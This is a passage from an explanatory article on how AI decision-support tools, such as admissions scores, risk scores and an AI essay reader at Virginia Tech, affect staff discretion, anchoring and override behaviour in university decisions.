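# How AI decision support affects human discretion and judgement in higher education

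## What discretion is and what a decision tool can do to it

Decision support is software whose output informs a decision that a person formally makes. Universities use it to admit applicants, advise students, mark work, recognise credit from other institutions, investigate misconduct and fund research. The software ranges from statistical models that estimate a student's risk of dropping out to large language models that read an essay and propose a mark. The dispute is over how much of the deciding staff still do, and whether the decisions get better or worse.

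Nearly all university staff now use AI, but few use it to decide about individuals. In EDUCAUSE's *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education*, a survey of 1,960 mostly American staff in autumn 2025, 94% had used AI tools for work in the previous six months and 6% had used them for "application screening", which may include job applications. *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than 5% of colleges surveyed in July 2025 used AI to review written application materials. That figure is probably already too low, since Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) described admissions departments across the country turning to AI for essays and transcripts.

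A lecturer marking a short essay out of 10 reads it, compares it with the marking criteria and the other essays, remembers that the class spent only a week on the topic, and settles on 8. With a decision tool, the same essay comes with a proposed mark of 5. The rules still allow the lecturer to give 8, 5 or something in between, but the lecturer now has to judge the proposed mark as well as the essay. This helps if the tool has caught a misquoted source, but does harm if the lecturer starts reading the essay for reasons to give it a 5.

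Discretion is the freedom a member of staff has, in rules and in practice, to choose among outcomes. Judgement is the weighing of evidence and aims to reach a decision, and a person can do it well or badly however much discretion they have. Suppose a tool proposes a mark of 5 for an essay, and the department forbids any mark more than one point away from the tool's. A lecturer who reads as carefully as before and thinks the essay is worth 8 can enter no more than 6, so the rule has reduced their discretion without changing their judgement. If there is no such rule, but the lecturer has forty essays left and skims the ones where the proposed mark looks plausible, their judgement is worse even though their discretion is intact.

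The words "in practice" matter in that definition because a department may allow any mark but demand a written justification and a second signature for each departure from the tool, which makes the formal freedom harder to use. Discretion can also move to somebody else. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites ethnographic work by Brayne and Christin in a police department and a criminal court, where algorithmic tools tended to shift discretion into less visible and less accountable parts of the organisation. The university equivalent would be the office that sets the risk level at which a student's name appears on an adviser's screen. The adviser may be free to do anything for the students on the list without having had any say in who is on it.

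### Forms of output

A tool widens staff's task when it gives them evidence or options they would not otherwise have considered. It narrows the task when it leaves them only to accept or reject one output, or when it keeps them from seeing some cases. Most forms of output can have either effect.

| Output | Example | How it can widen the task | How it can narrow the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | A 70% estimated risk that a student will drop out | Sums up records that an adviser has no time to read | The number replaces the records |
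| Flag | A warning that an essay resembles AI-written text | Draws attention to a case nobody had looked at | Cases without a flag get no look |
| Ranking | Applicants in order of predicted success | Lifts an applicant whom a tired reader would have passed over | Staff stop reading partway down |
| Single recommendation | "Refuse credit for this course" | Gives staff a second opinion | Leaves only yes or no |
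| List of options | Five local courses that may match one taken elsewhere | Shows matches that staff did not know about | Courses missing from the list drop out of consideration |
| Highlighted evidence | Passages of an essay that bear on one criterion | Points to a detail the reader had missed | The reader skips the rest |

The labels overlap in practice because staff can treat a score or a list as a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, note that people read recommendations into scores. A doctor who sees a high predicted risk, for example, takes it as advice to order the test. An adviser who sees a score of 70% in red is in a similar position. A list of five options also becomes a single recommendation if staff learn that the top one is usually right and stop looking at the other four.

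Staff can also use flags and rankings for triage, which means sorting cases so that some get more human attention than others, or none. Triage is hard to assess from the decisions staff make, because some cases may never get a decision. An adviser with 300 students and a list of the 30 at highest risk may do better work on those 30 than on any student before, but may make no decisions about the other 270.

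### When discretion adds value

The economic case for letting people depart from a tool rests on contextual information, meaning facts relevant to the decision that the person has and the tool lacks. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) observes that college advisers learn about students' interests, struggles and personalities in meetings. The software works from administrative data. The case against is that giving people discretion also brings in their errors. People are biased, meaning they systematically favour the wrong candidates, and inconsistent, meaning they may judge the same file differently on Monday morning and Friday afternoon.

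Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a way to see which of the two dominates. They studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service work, of the kind done in call centres or data entry. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and encouraged their hiring managers to take the rating into account without obliging them to follow it. In the model that Hoffman and colleagues use, a manager values a hire at

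(1 − k) × a + k × b,

where a is the worker's value to the firm, b is anything else that attracts the manager (shared hobbies, say, or a trait that the manager wrongly believes to matter), and k, between 0 and 1, is the degree of bias. The manager also gets a private and imperfect signal of a, for instance from an interview.

Managers in this model go against the test more often when their private signal is informative, and also when k is high, so we can't tell why they depart from the test by counting how often they do it. We can learn more from the quality of the workers they hire. If managers depart from the test only when they have useful information, those who do it more often should end up with better workers. If they end up with worse ones, bias or error must be part of the explanation.

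Hoffman and colleagues counted an "exception" when a manager hired a yellow applicant over an unhired green one, or a red applicant over an unhired yellow or green one. To make the comparison fair, they divided the number of exceptions by the largest number the pool allowed. For example, if three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, a manager who hires one of each colour passes over two greens for one yellow, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would make six, the maximum, so the manager's exception rate is two sixths, or one third. The rate averaged 22% across the real pools.

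Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer, in jobs where the median worker left after 99 days and the firm had paid for several weeks of training. But managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed about 6% less time, even compared with colleagues at the same location who had similar applicant pools. Some passed-over applicants were hired there in a later month, which allows a more direct check. Greens first passed over for a red stayed roughly 14% longer than the red, and yellows roughly 12% longer. Managers also did not seem to be giving up length of stay for speed. Where the firms recorded output per hour, exceptions showed no sign of raising it.

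This result needs care because managers did not receive discretion at random. The data also lack job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow after every green had declined looks like one who ignored the test. (The finding holds in pools with at least as many greens as vacancies, where this is less likely.) The larger problem for a university is that each worker in the study performed one simple task alone, and Hoffman and colleagues say that a manager's private signals may be worth more where the work is skilled and complex. As one example, they cite Li and Agha's finding that expert reviewers of scientific funding proposals know things about quality that CVs and other metrics do not reveal. The study shows that overriding a useful test can do harm on average, but not that an admissions tutor or a grant panel would do the same harm. Any university that recorded its overrides and what happened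 afterwards could apply the same method.

According to the review in Lee and colleagues, field studies from other public services found that discretion in using algorithmic risk scores reduced a racial disparity in one place and added to one in another. Call screeners at a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, combined a risk score with their own judgement, and the gap between their referral rates for Black and white children was 9%, compared with the 20% that the algorithm alone would have produced. In Kentucky, judges received a default bail recommendation based on risk scores and overrode it to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

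### When disagreeing with the tool is costly

McLaughlin and Spiess drop the assumption, made so far, that a person overrides the tool whenever they think it is wrong. In their model, a recommendation informs the person but also becomes a default that is risky to depart from. One motive for following it is to avoid blame, since an auditor, a manager or an angry parent can more easily point to a mistake made by overruling the tool than to one made by following it. The other motive is psychological, because people tend to feel losses more than equal gains and the recommendation sets the point from which they measure a loss.

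Suppose an adviser must decide whether a student with weak grades may enter an advanced course or has to repeat the introductory one. The university counts the harm of holding back a student who would have passed as 1, and the harm of letting through a student who then fails as 3. To minimise expected harm to the university, the adviser should let the student through whenever the chance of failure is at most 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. Now suppose a decision tool recommends repeating, and the adviser expects trouble if they overrule it and the student fails. If the adviser counts that trouble as a further harm of 4, the cut-off falls to 1 / (1 + 3 + 4), or 12.5%. An adviser who puts the chance of failure at 20%, having already taken the tool's advice into account, will then make the student repeat the course, although by the university's weighting the student should go on. This can happen even when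 the adviser is not biased or badly informed and no rule prevents the right decision.

The adviser's contextual information is lost here. McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate this with an abstract case in which the person and the tool each see one number between 0 and 1, drawn independently, and the outcome is bad when the two add up to 1 or more. Both kinds of mistake are equally serious. A person deciding alone, who is cautious whenever their own number is above one half, is wrong 25% of the time. Suppose a tool then recommends caution whenever its number is above one half. A person who combines this sensibly with their own number becomes more cautious when the tool recommends caution and bolder when it doesn't, and errors fall to 12.5%. But if being wrong after going against the tool is so unpleasant that the person always follows it, errors rise to 25% again, because the decision no longer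 uses the person's own information.

In that case the person does no worse than without help, because person and tool happen to be equally good. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation leads to worse decisions than none. This could not happen with a person who felt no such pressure and read the recommendation correctly, since the extra information would do no harm. They also find that the pressure matters most in hard cases. Someone who is certain of the answer has no mistake to fear, but someone almost evenly split between two options may choose the one that better protects them from blame.

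Their remedies change the tool's design. If staff are reluctant to overrule a particular recommendation, the tool should make it less often, even if this means advising something other than what it would decide alone. The tool can also return "don't know" or withhold its score in uncertain cases. Withholding the score loses some information, but the person then decides without a default to depart from. These remedies are theoretical and assume that the designer knows how much pressure staff feel to follow the tool, which a university could find hard to measure. It would find it easier to reduce that pressure directly, for example by removing any rule that requires a second signature only for overrides.

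### What an override rate can and cannot show

An override is a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. Universities and vendors can easily count overrides and calculate the adoption rate, which is the share of recommendations that staff accept, but neither figure measures whether the staff or the tool was right.

Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no recommendations and is right in 80 of 100 cases. Staff override it in 20 cases, correcting an error in 12 and introducing one in 8. They end up with 80 + 12 − 8 = 84 right decisions, which is better than the tool alone. If they instead corrected 8 errors and introduced 12, they would end up with 80 + 8 − 12 = 76, and the university would have done better to let the tool decide. The override rate is 20% and the adoption rate is 80% in both scenarios, so neither rate shows whether staff improved on the tool.

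The second office's staff do know something the tool does not, but they override the tool too often. If they had picked 20 cases to override at random, they would on average have corrected 4 of the tool's errors and overturned 16 right answers, leaving 68 right decisions in 100. They scored 76 because they caught twice as many errors as that. Taking away their discretion would gain 4 right decisions in 100 but lose what they know. Getting them to override only when they are surest might gain more.

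No single override rate suits every tool. If a tool is right in 95 cases out of 100, 20 overrides can correct at most 5 errors and must add at least 15, so at most 85 of the final decisions will be right. An office that was right to override a weak tool often will do damage if it overrides a strong one at the same rate. A fall in overrides after an upgrade may mean that staff have noticed the improvement, or that they have stopped checking.

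The arithmetic also needs a right answer, which many university decisions don't have. Lee and colleagues make this point about selective admissions, where officers weigh several aims that share no common scale. Lee and colleagues therefore examine only whether a different score for the same applicant would change the decision. The problem is slightly smaller in marking, where a second examiner's mark can serve as a comparison, though that mark is also a judgement.

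### Anchoring, automation bias and algorithm aversion

Where the output is a number, researchers can measure its influence more finely than by counting overrides. The usual measure is the weight of advice, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on computer assistance for pathologists, takes from earlier work by Harvey and Fischer. A person gives an initial estimate, sees the advice, and gives a final one. Then

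weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

In the earlier example, the lecturer's own mark was 8 and the tool proposed 5. If the final mark is 7, the weight is (7 − 8) / (5 − 8), or one third. The lecturer has moved a third of the way towards the tool's mark, so the final mark is two thirds of 8 plus one third of 5. A weight of 0 means that the person kept their first estimate, and 1 means that they fully adopted the advice. The weight is negative when someone moves away from the advice and above 1 when they overshoot it. The formula divides by zero when the advice matches the first estimate, so it cannot be used for cases where the tool only confirmed what the person thought.

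A weight of one third may be too low or too high, depending on the mark the essay deserved. If it deserved a 5, the lecturer moved too little, and if it deserved an 8, the lecturer should not have moved at all. The weight can only be calculated if the lecturer records a first mark before seeing the tool's. A lecturer who sees the 5 on opening the file never forms an independent mark, so the tool's influence can't be measured afterwards.

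That order of events matters because of anchoring, the pull of a first number or answer on a later judgement, even when the first is irrelevant or wrong. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists anchoring among the most robust and widely replicated findings in research on human decisions. In the original experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the starting number shifted people's answers to an estimation question by 20 percentage points, which *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) uses as its human benchmark. Anchoring is easy to confuse with sensible use of advice. A lecturer who moves from 8 to 7 because the tool usually marks well is treating its 5 as evidence, whereas one who would have moved just as far towards a number picked at random has been anchored. The weight of advice is one third in both cases, so to tell them apart researchers have to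 vary the quality of the advice and see whether people respond to the difference.

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. A lecturer who accepts a tool's wrong mark with the misread paragraph on the screen has not done the checking that the arrangement depends on, but is not at fault if no reader could have caught the error. An experiment by Sele and Chugunova, cited in a review by Lee and colleagues, found that people monitoring a tool were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. But in a study of child welfare screening by De-Arteaga and colleagues, cited in the same review, workers were less likely to follow a score when it misstated the risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Automation bias is therefore a real risk, but a university cannot assume it will always occur.

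Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people discount a machine's advice more than its record warrants. They typically do this after seeing the machine err, and may continue to even when it still outperforms the human alternative. In some experiments, however, lay people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person, which researchers call algorithm appreciation.

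An office, or even one person, can make both errors. A marker may accept the tool's plausible 6 for an essay when the tool has missed a copied paragraph, then reject its sound 4 for the next essay because the tool got something badly wrong last week. The first error lowers the override rate and the second raises it, so the overall rate can be exactly what a manager would expect from careful staff. The university would have to look at the essays again to tell whether the staff had been careful.

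## An admissions score shown beside each application

In the 2022 admissions cycle, officers at a highly selective American university read 19,545 applications, each with a computer-generated score from 1 to 10 beside it. Lee and colleagues built two models to produce the scores and randomised which model's score the officers saw. Applicants were admitted about as often when officers saw the higher of their two scores as when officers saw the lower. This is good evidence against the fear that someone's future will depend on an arbitrary choice of software, but much weaker evidence about how the score affected the officers' judgement.

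### The officers and their score

The officers practise holistic review, judging the whole applicant, including essays, recommendation letters and circumstances, without a fixed formula. They are also putting together a class. *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model* (Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims, 2023) gives the example of a cellist whose chances fall once the university has admitted another, because the orchestra needs other instruments too.

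Their account of the same office two years earlier shows why it wanted a score. Each officer covered certain regions, a larger team of outside readers helped with the first reading, and together they had about three months for 11,740 regular applications. The office set the reading order by sorting applicants into top, middle and bottom pools, mainly by their results on the SAT and similar admissions tests. Readers began with the top pool but read every application.

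This sorting stopped working when the university made the tests optional during the pandemic. Its replacement was a statistical model trained on past decisions to estimate each applicant's chance of admission. The model therefore predicts the office's decision, not how well the student would do. In a trial on 2,650 past applications, Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims used it to form a top pool the same size as the old one. The new pool contained 91.9% of the applicants the office had admitted, compared with 82.5% for the old one.

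To produce the score, the researchers ranked all applicants by their estimated chance of admission and divided the ranking into ten equal groups, with 10 the highest. An applicant with a 7 ranks roughly a tenth of the pool above one with a 6. The score doesn't show how much higher the estimated chance is, and at a university that admits about one applicant in twenty, that chance is low over most of the scale. Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims also warn that an applicant in group 10 is not necessarily stronger than one in group 9, since the model uses only part of the file. The models in the 2022 experiment did not use recommendation letters, school counsellors' reports or SAT scores.

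Officers could use the score to decide which files to read first, and the university hoped it would stop hurried readers from overlooking strong applicants. No stage of the process had a cut-off score. Officers still made the final decision, and could admit an applicant who scored 2 and reject one who scored 10.

### Two models that give different scores

The experiment depends on predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines this as when competing models perform almost equally well but make conflicting predictions about some individuals. In a well-known dataset of criminal defendants, one model was only 1% less accurate than the best model but gave the opposite prediction for more than 17% of people.

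They also prove a limit on how often the predictions of two such models can conflict. Suppose one yes-or-no model is wrong about 10% of people and another about 11%. Wherever their predictions conflict, one of them must be wrong, so they can conflict for at most 10 + 11 = 21% of people. Less accurate models can conflict more often, and admission to a selective university is hard to predict. In *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, Jinsook Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024) studied ranking models for a selective, engineering-focused university and found that at most 9% of applicants consistently landed in the top 20%. Removing race from the model, which American universities have had to do since a 2023 Supreme Court ruling, made the rankings more arbitrary for most applicants.

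For an experimenter, this instability is useful. Nobody could decently give a real applicant a worse score on purpose to see what happens. But if two models are equally defensible, a researcher can choose between them at random without giving anyone a score known to be inferior. (Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the applicants who drew the lower score still bore a real consequence of the design.)

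The researchers built the two models in the same way, but trained Model 1 on the regular applicants of 2020–21 and Model 2 on those of both 2019–20 and 2020–21. When comparing a random admitted applicant with a random rejected one from 2020–21, Model 1 ranked the admitted applicant higher 86.9% of the time and Model 2 87.8%. However, Model 2's older data might have made it worse for the coming year.

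Even so, the models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, or 73.2% of the total. These scores were two points apart on average, though only one point apart in 45% of cases. Differences were most common in the middle of the scale. The researchers computed both scores before the reading began, drew one at random for each applicant and showed only that one. The officers did not know which model it came from.

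### Measuring sensitivity to the score

Lee and colleagues call the quantity they want to estimate algorithmic sensitivity. It is the average, over all applicants with two different scores, of

Y(higher score shown) − Y(lower score shown),

where Y is 1 if the university admits the applicant and 0 if it does not. A sensitivity of zero means that decisions did not depend on which score the officers saw. A positive value means that the higher score helped, and a negative one that officers tended to go against it.

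Each applicant has only one score on display, so no one can observe both terms for the same person. But the displayed score is chosen at random, so comparing groups of applicants gives an estimate of the sensitivity. Suppose 1,000 applicants score higher under Model 1 than under Model 2. About 500 of them will have the higher score on display and 500 the lower, and the two halves should be alike in everything else. If the university admits 25 from the first half and 20 from the second, the rates are 5% and 4%, and the sensitivity is one percentage point. Suppose another 1,000 applicants score higher under Model 2, and the university admits 20 from each half. The sensitivity is then zero for this group and half a percentage point for all 2,000 applicants.

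In the real data, applicants whom Model 1 favoured had an admission rate of 4.48% when officers saw the higher score and 4.20% when they saw the lower. For those whom Model 2 favoured, the rates were 4.27% and 3.71%. Overall, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33 and a p-value of 0.21. If the choice of score made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

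Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, from the lowest group to the highest. This does not by itself show that the scores influenced officers. The models had learned to predict this office's decisions, so their scores would track admissions even if no officer had seen them.

### Larger gaps and stronger applicants

If officers were following the score, a large gap between the two scores should matter more than a small one. Here are the estimated effects, in percentage points, of showing the higher score:

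| Gap between the two scores | Applicants | Effect when Model 1's score was higher | Effect when Model 2's score was higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 3,880 | +1.1 | +1.4 |
| 3 | 2,213 | +3.7 | +1.0 |
| 4 | 1,156 | −2.8 | +3.7 |
| 5 | 462 | −3.8 | −4.7 |
| 6 | 164 | +2.4 | 0.0 |

Lee and colleagues print the Model 1 effects with the wrong signs, as the admission rates beside them show. At a gap of three points, for example, the university admitted 5.3% of applicants when the higher score was displayed and 1.6% when the lower one was, so the effect is positive.

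With the signs corrected, the effects still show no steady pattern. Three of the twelve are significant at the 5% level (the two of +3.7 and the −4.7), where chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. The positive effects at gaps of two and three points look like what a real influence would produce, and they deserve another test. But it is hard to see why officers would follow the score when the gap is three points and go against it when the gap is five. There were also very few admissions at the wide gaps. Of the 462 applicants with a gap of five points, the university admitted 12, and officers had seen the lower score for 11 of those.

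Most applicants with two different scores had little chance of admission anyway, which could hide an influence on the few who did. Lee and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 3,561 applicants to whom at least one model had given a 9 or a 10. With the same correction of signs, the average effect for this group is about +0.5 points, but the group is smaller and the standard errors imply a margin of about two points either way. Since only around 9% of these applicants were admitted, an effect large enough to matter is still possible.

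The estimates for demographic groups are also imprecise. The higher score raised admission by 1.6 points among applicants from under-represented minorities, with a standard error of 1.2. That is compatible with no effect and with an effect of four points.

### How much the null result rules out

The 95% confidence interval for the main estimate runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points. The upper limit is roughly a quarter of the admission rate among these applicants, which was only about 4%. Out of 1,000 such applicants, about 40 would get in with the lower score on display. With the higher score, the best estimate is 44 and the upper limit is 51. The experiment rules out the displayed score largely determining who gets in, but not an effect big enough to matter to an applicant shown with the lower score.

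The 0.42 points may partly reflect the order in which officers read applications, as well as the score's effect on their judgement. Jinsook Lee and colleagues, drawing on conversations with the admissions team they studied, describe officers adding good applicants to the class as they read, so that the class may be full before they reach equally good ones further down. If officers in the experiment read high-scoring applications first, the displayed score could also have helped those applicants by getting their files read while places remained.

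The experiment estimates how an applicant's chances depend on their own displayed score. Competition for places limits what one can infer from this about a change of policy. Dong, Garg and Dean point out in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* that decisions in selective admissions are not independent across applicants. Even if the effect of an applicant's own score were large, giving everybody a higher score would not create more places.

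A larger difficulty is that the result has two possible explanations. Officers may have paid the score little attention, or they may have used it a good deal but treated a 6 and a 7 as much the same. An officer who reads every file scored 8 or above with special care and skims anything below 4 relies heavily on the score. But when the models' scores differ by one point, this officer would treat most applicants the same way whichever score was shown. An earlier version of the paper called the measured quantity "algorithmic reliance", but "sensitivity" is the better name because an officer can rely on a score without being swayed by small changes in it.

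The design also cannot detect the influence of anything the two models have in common. Both were trained on the same office's past decisions, and neither had access to recommendation letters. Suppose an applicant has an ordinary record and an extraordinary letter from a physics teacher, and both models give a 3. If the 3 leads the officer to read quickly and miss the letter, the score has done harm, but the experiment would not detect it because the officer would have seen a 3 whichever model was randomly chosen.

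The researchers would have needed a group of applications with no score to detect that harm or the benefit the university hoped for, but every officer in the experiment saw a score for every applicant. The result therefore does not show whether the scores led officers to strong applicants they would have missed or drew their attention away from applicants with low scores. Lee and colleagues also point out that the result does not show that the officers were catching the models' mistakes.

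### Possible reasons for the small effect

Lee and colleagues think several features of the setting may have helped officers discount the score, if they were actively doing so. Officers had essays, letters and background information to weigh against it. They were experienced, and their institution expected them to use discretion. The university presented the score as a rough signal for directing attention, with no threshold and no recommendation to admit or reject. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not vary any of these features, so it cannot show whether any of them mattered.

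Data from before the model existed give some support to the first explanation. In 2019–20, women made up 28.5% of the top pool that the office formed from test scores, and under-represented minorities made up 8.8%. In the admitted class, those shares were 51.4% and 30.0%. So the office had already departed a long way from an earlier sorting tool, at least in the makeup of the class it chose. This is consistent with holistic review weakening a score's influence, though it doesn't prove that it did so again in 2022.

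Admissions readers who are not swayed by a score may still judge poorly. *Qualitative Information in Undergraduate Admissions* (2022), a study of recommendation letters at a selective campus, cautions that subjective decisions may be no fairer than purely quantitative ones. Holistic review may give readers more room to favour applicants from advantaged backgrounds. An office's decisions could be unaffected by an arbitrary difference between two models and still be unfair in the same way every year.

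Officers did not seem to anchor strongly on the displayed number, since the higher score gave no clear advantage. The explanations for this suggest that the score might have a larger effect on less experienced staff, or on officers who had to justify each departure from it. The effect might also be larger where the score is tied to a next step, as at Virginia Tech, where a large enough gap between a human and an AI essay score brings in another human reader.

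### Judges with risk scores

Criminal courts are a useful comparison because judges are also experienced professionals who make the final decision. In 2002 Virginia gave its judges a risk score for many people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. If the score was below a set line, a ticked box on the front page recommended an alternative to the usual jail or prison sentence. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just on either side of the line, who were otherwise much alike. Those who narrowly got the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

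The tool clearly influenced Virginia's judges, although they followed its recommendation of an alternative sentence in only 44% of cases. They often departed from it because they saw youth as a ground for leniency, in keeping with a long legal tradition, while the tool counted youth as a strong sign of risk. An admissions officer who puts the needs of the class ahead of an applicant's predicted chance of admission departs from the score for a similar kind of reason.

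Comparing 6 points with 0.42 overstates the contrast with admissions, because admission is much rarer than jail. As a proportion of the admission rate, the upper limit of the admissions estimate is about as large as the effect on sentence length in Virginia. The tools also differed, in that Virginia judges saw a recommendation that changed at a fixed cutoff, while the admissions officers saw a number with no cutoff.

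Evidence from Kentucky suggests that this difference matters. Albright studied bail decisions there between 2011 and 2013, when the risk predictions given to judges stayed the same but the recommendations attached to them changed. The recommendations affected the judges' decisions independently of the predictions. This fits the idea that the admissions score had little influence because it recommended nothing, but the evidence comes from a different profession, and a university would have to test the idea on its own staff.

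People's responses to a score can also fade over time. After Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011, the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a report by The Intercept (2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of that rise had disappeared. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* attributes the decline to judges returning to their previous habits. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia also appeared to use risk scores less over time. The admissions experiment covers a single cycle, so it cannot show whether officers had already lost interest in the score or would come to trust it more.

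An average can also hide differences between individuals. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments* found that when a tool recommended release, 15% of judges agreed less than 40% of the time and 22% agreed more than 70% of the time. If some admissions officers leaned towards the score and others reacted against it, their effects could cancel out. An applicant's chances would then depend on which officer covered their region as well as on which model was picked at random. Separate estimates for each officer would help settle this, but they would be rough because there were so few admissions per officer.

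A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, has run the comparison that the admissions study lacks, between decisions made with and without a score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, in which staff gave the judge a risk score and a recommendation if the case number was even, and neither if it was odd. Having the score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. An admissions office could do the same with application numbers, while still having somebody read every file, to learn whether its officers admit different people when they have a score. Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims called for a randomised trial of their model to answer that question.

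## AI readers that decide which applications get more human attention

In the 2022 admissions experiment, officers read every file regardless of the score shown with it. At Virginia Tech, a large public university in the United States, an AI score now helps determine how many people read an application essay. Until 2025, two people scored each essay. Now one person and one AI reader score it, and a second person reads it only if the two scores differ enough.

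### Virginia Tech's second reader

Applicants write four essays of up to 120 words each for Virginia Tech's *Ut Prosim Profile*, including one on how they contribute to a community that is important to them. The person and the AI score the same essays on the same 12-point scale. Admissions staff still decide whom to admit based on the whole application. Juan Espinoza, the vice provost who runs enrolment, has said that this decision depends mainly on grades, the difficulty of an applicant's courses and their intended subject.

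According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), a second person reads the essay if the human and AI scores differ by more than two points. Under the old system, two people scored each essay, and a third read it only if their scores differed by more than four points. Scores of 9 and 6 now lead to another human reading, which they would not have done before.

Virginia Tech (2025) presented the lower limit as a way to ensure accuracy. Espinoza gave a different reason in The Acronym's *Colleges Are Using AI To Read Your Application* (2026), an article in a high school newspaper. He wanted to make sure the AI did not disagree with readers more often than two people would with each other. This makes sense if the AI's scores are closer to a reader's than another person's would be. Although a lower limit produces more disagreements for any given set of scores, a limit of two points might then send about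 as many essays to another reader as the limit of four used to.

Close agreement between Virginia Tech's AI reader and human readers is weak evidence that it scores essays on the same qualities they do, because an AI can also get close by avoiding extreme scores. A model that gave every essay a 7 would always be within two points of a reader whose scores ranged from 5 to 9. Virginia Tech's AI reader is surely much better than that, but it consists of three language models that vote on the score, which makes stray extreme scores rarer.

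### Errors that both readers make

Suppose one person and the AI score each of 10,000 essays, and a second person reads the 5% on which their scores disagree. (These figures are illustrative, because Virginia Tech's announcements don't give its disagreement rate.) That makes 10,500 human readings. Having two people read every essay would take 20,000, plus a few third readings, so using the AI saves nearly half the work. But if the person and the AI both score one of the other 9,500 essays too low, nobody reads it again.

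The disagreement rate does not show how often the person and the AI agreed on a wrong score. An office with 500 disagreements could have 50 of these shared errors or 500. To estimate the number, the office could send a random 2% of the essays on which the scores agreed, or 190 essays, to a second person. That person should find about one shared error if there are 50 in all, and about ten if there are 500.

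Two human readers also share errors, and the old rule allowed larger gaps between their scores. The important question is whether the AI shares more of the first reader's errors than another person would. It probably repeats fewer careless errors, since it has no particular reason to miss the point of an essay that a tired reader misunderstood. But it may repeat more habitual errors. According to The Acronym, the university developed the tool on hundreds of thousands of essays from the past seven admission cycles, and a model that learns from readers' scores also learns to undervalue what those readers tend to undervalue.

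Suppose an applicant writes about interpreting for her grandparents at the hospital, and only one reader in four would count this as service to a community. With two readers picked at random, the chance that at least one would count it is 1 − 0.75², or 44%. With one reader and an AI that scores as most readers would, the chance is 25%. The second reader would not always have changed the result, but replacing that person with an AI makes the office less likely to hear an unusual opinion.

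Virginia Tech could measure this loss without any new reading, because two people scored each of its past essays. It could take essays that weren't used to develop the AI and compare the AI's score with one of the two human scores. It could then count the disagreements that the new process would miss, which are the essays where those two scores agree but the other human score is very different.

A reader who scores an essay before seeing the AI's score cannot anchor on it. The university describes the AI as confirming the human score, which suggests that the person scores first, but its FAQs do not specify whether readers can see the AI's score.

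### Results of the first cycle

The Acronym reported in March 2026 that the AI had saved 8,000 hours and that decisions for early action applicants, who apply by an earlier deadline, had gone out more than a month sooner than usual. Both are benefits, but neither measures how well anyone judged the essays.

The saving also looks more like a projection than a measurement. Espinoza had already given Gecker (2025) a figure of at least 8,000 hours in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout*, based on the previous year's applications and an average of two minutes per essay. That year's 57,622 applicants wrote about 230,000 essays, at four each, and reading every essay once would take about 7,700 hours. The 8,000 hours is therefore roughly the time needed for one human reading of every essay, without subtracting anything for the essays that went to a second person. The earlier decisions are also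 partly due to the university moving its early deadline forward by two weeks in the same year.

Virginia Tech promised to evaluate the outcomes, and Espinoza told The Acronym that the findings would influence whether the AI stays. EDUCAUSE's *Behind the Algorithm* (2026), a conference session held in September, advertised "outcomes observed" at Virginia Tech. But as of early October 2026, Virginia Tech's admissions news listed no article on the AI reader's results. The most useful figures would be how often the AI and human scores disagreed, and which of the two was closer to the second person's score. A second person could also read a random sample of the essays on which the scores agreed. Reading 2% of 230,000 essays would take about 150 hours, which is little compared with the time the AI saves.

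The university defends its use of the AI by citing the volume of essays, reader fatigue and the need for consistent scores. With about 200 readers and two readings per essay, each reader had about 2,300 essays to score, or 77 hours of work at two minutes each. People who read that much get tired, and an applicant's score should not depend on whether a reader reached their essay first or last in the evening.

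Consistent scoring is less valuable if the scores are wrong. A human reader who dislikes informal prose harms only the applicants whose essays they read, while a model that marks down informal prose harms everyone who writes that way until somebody corrects it. The process can catch this error when the human reader scores an essay much higher than the AI does, but not when the reader also dislikes informal prose.

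### GRADE and the shorter review

The University of Texas at Austin had an earlier and much larger dispute about reproducing past judgements. In 2013, its computer science department began using a system called GRADE (GRaduate ADmissions Evaluator) in its review of doctoral applicants. Until then, the committee had given every file at least two full reviews, and up to five if it was undecided. Each review took 10 to 30 minutes. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013), in *GRADE*, estimated that by 2013 this process would have required about 1,400 reviews and 700 hours of faculty time.

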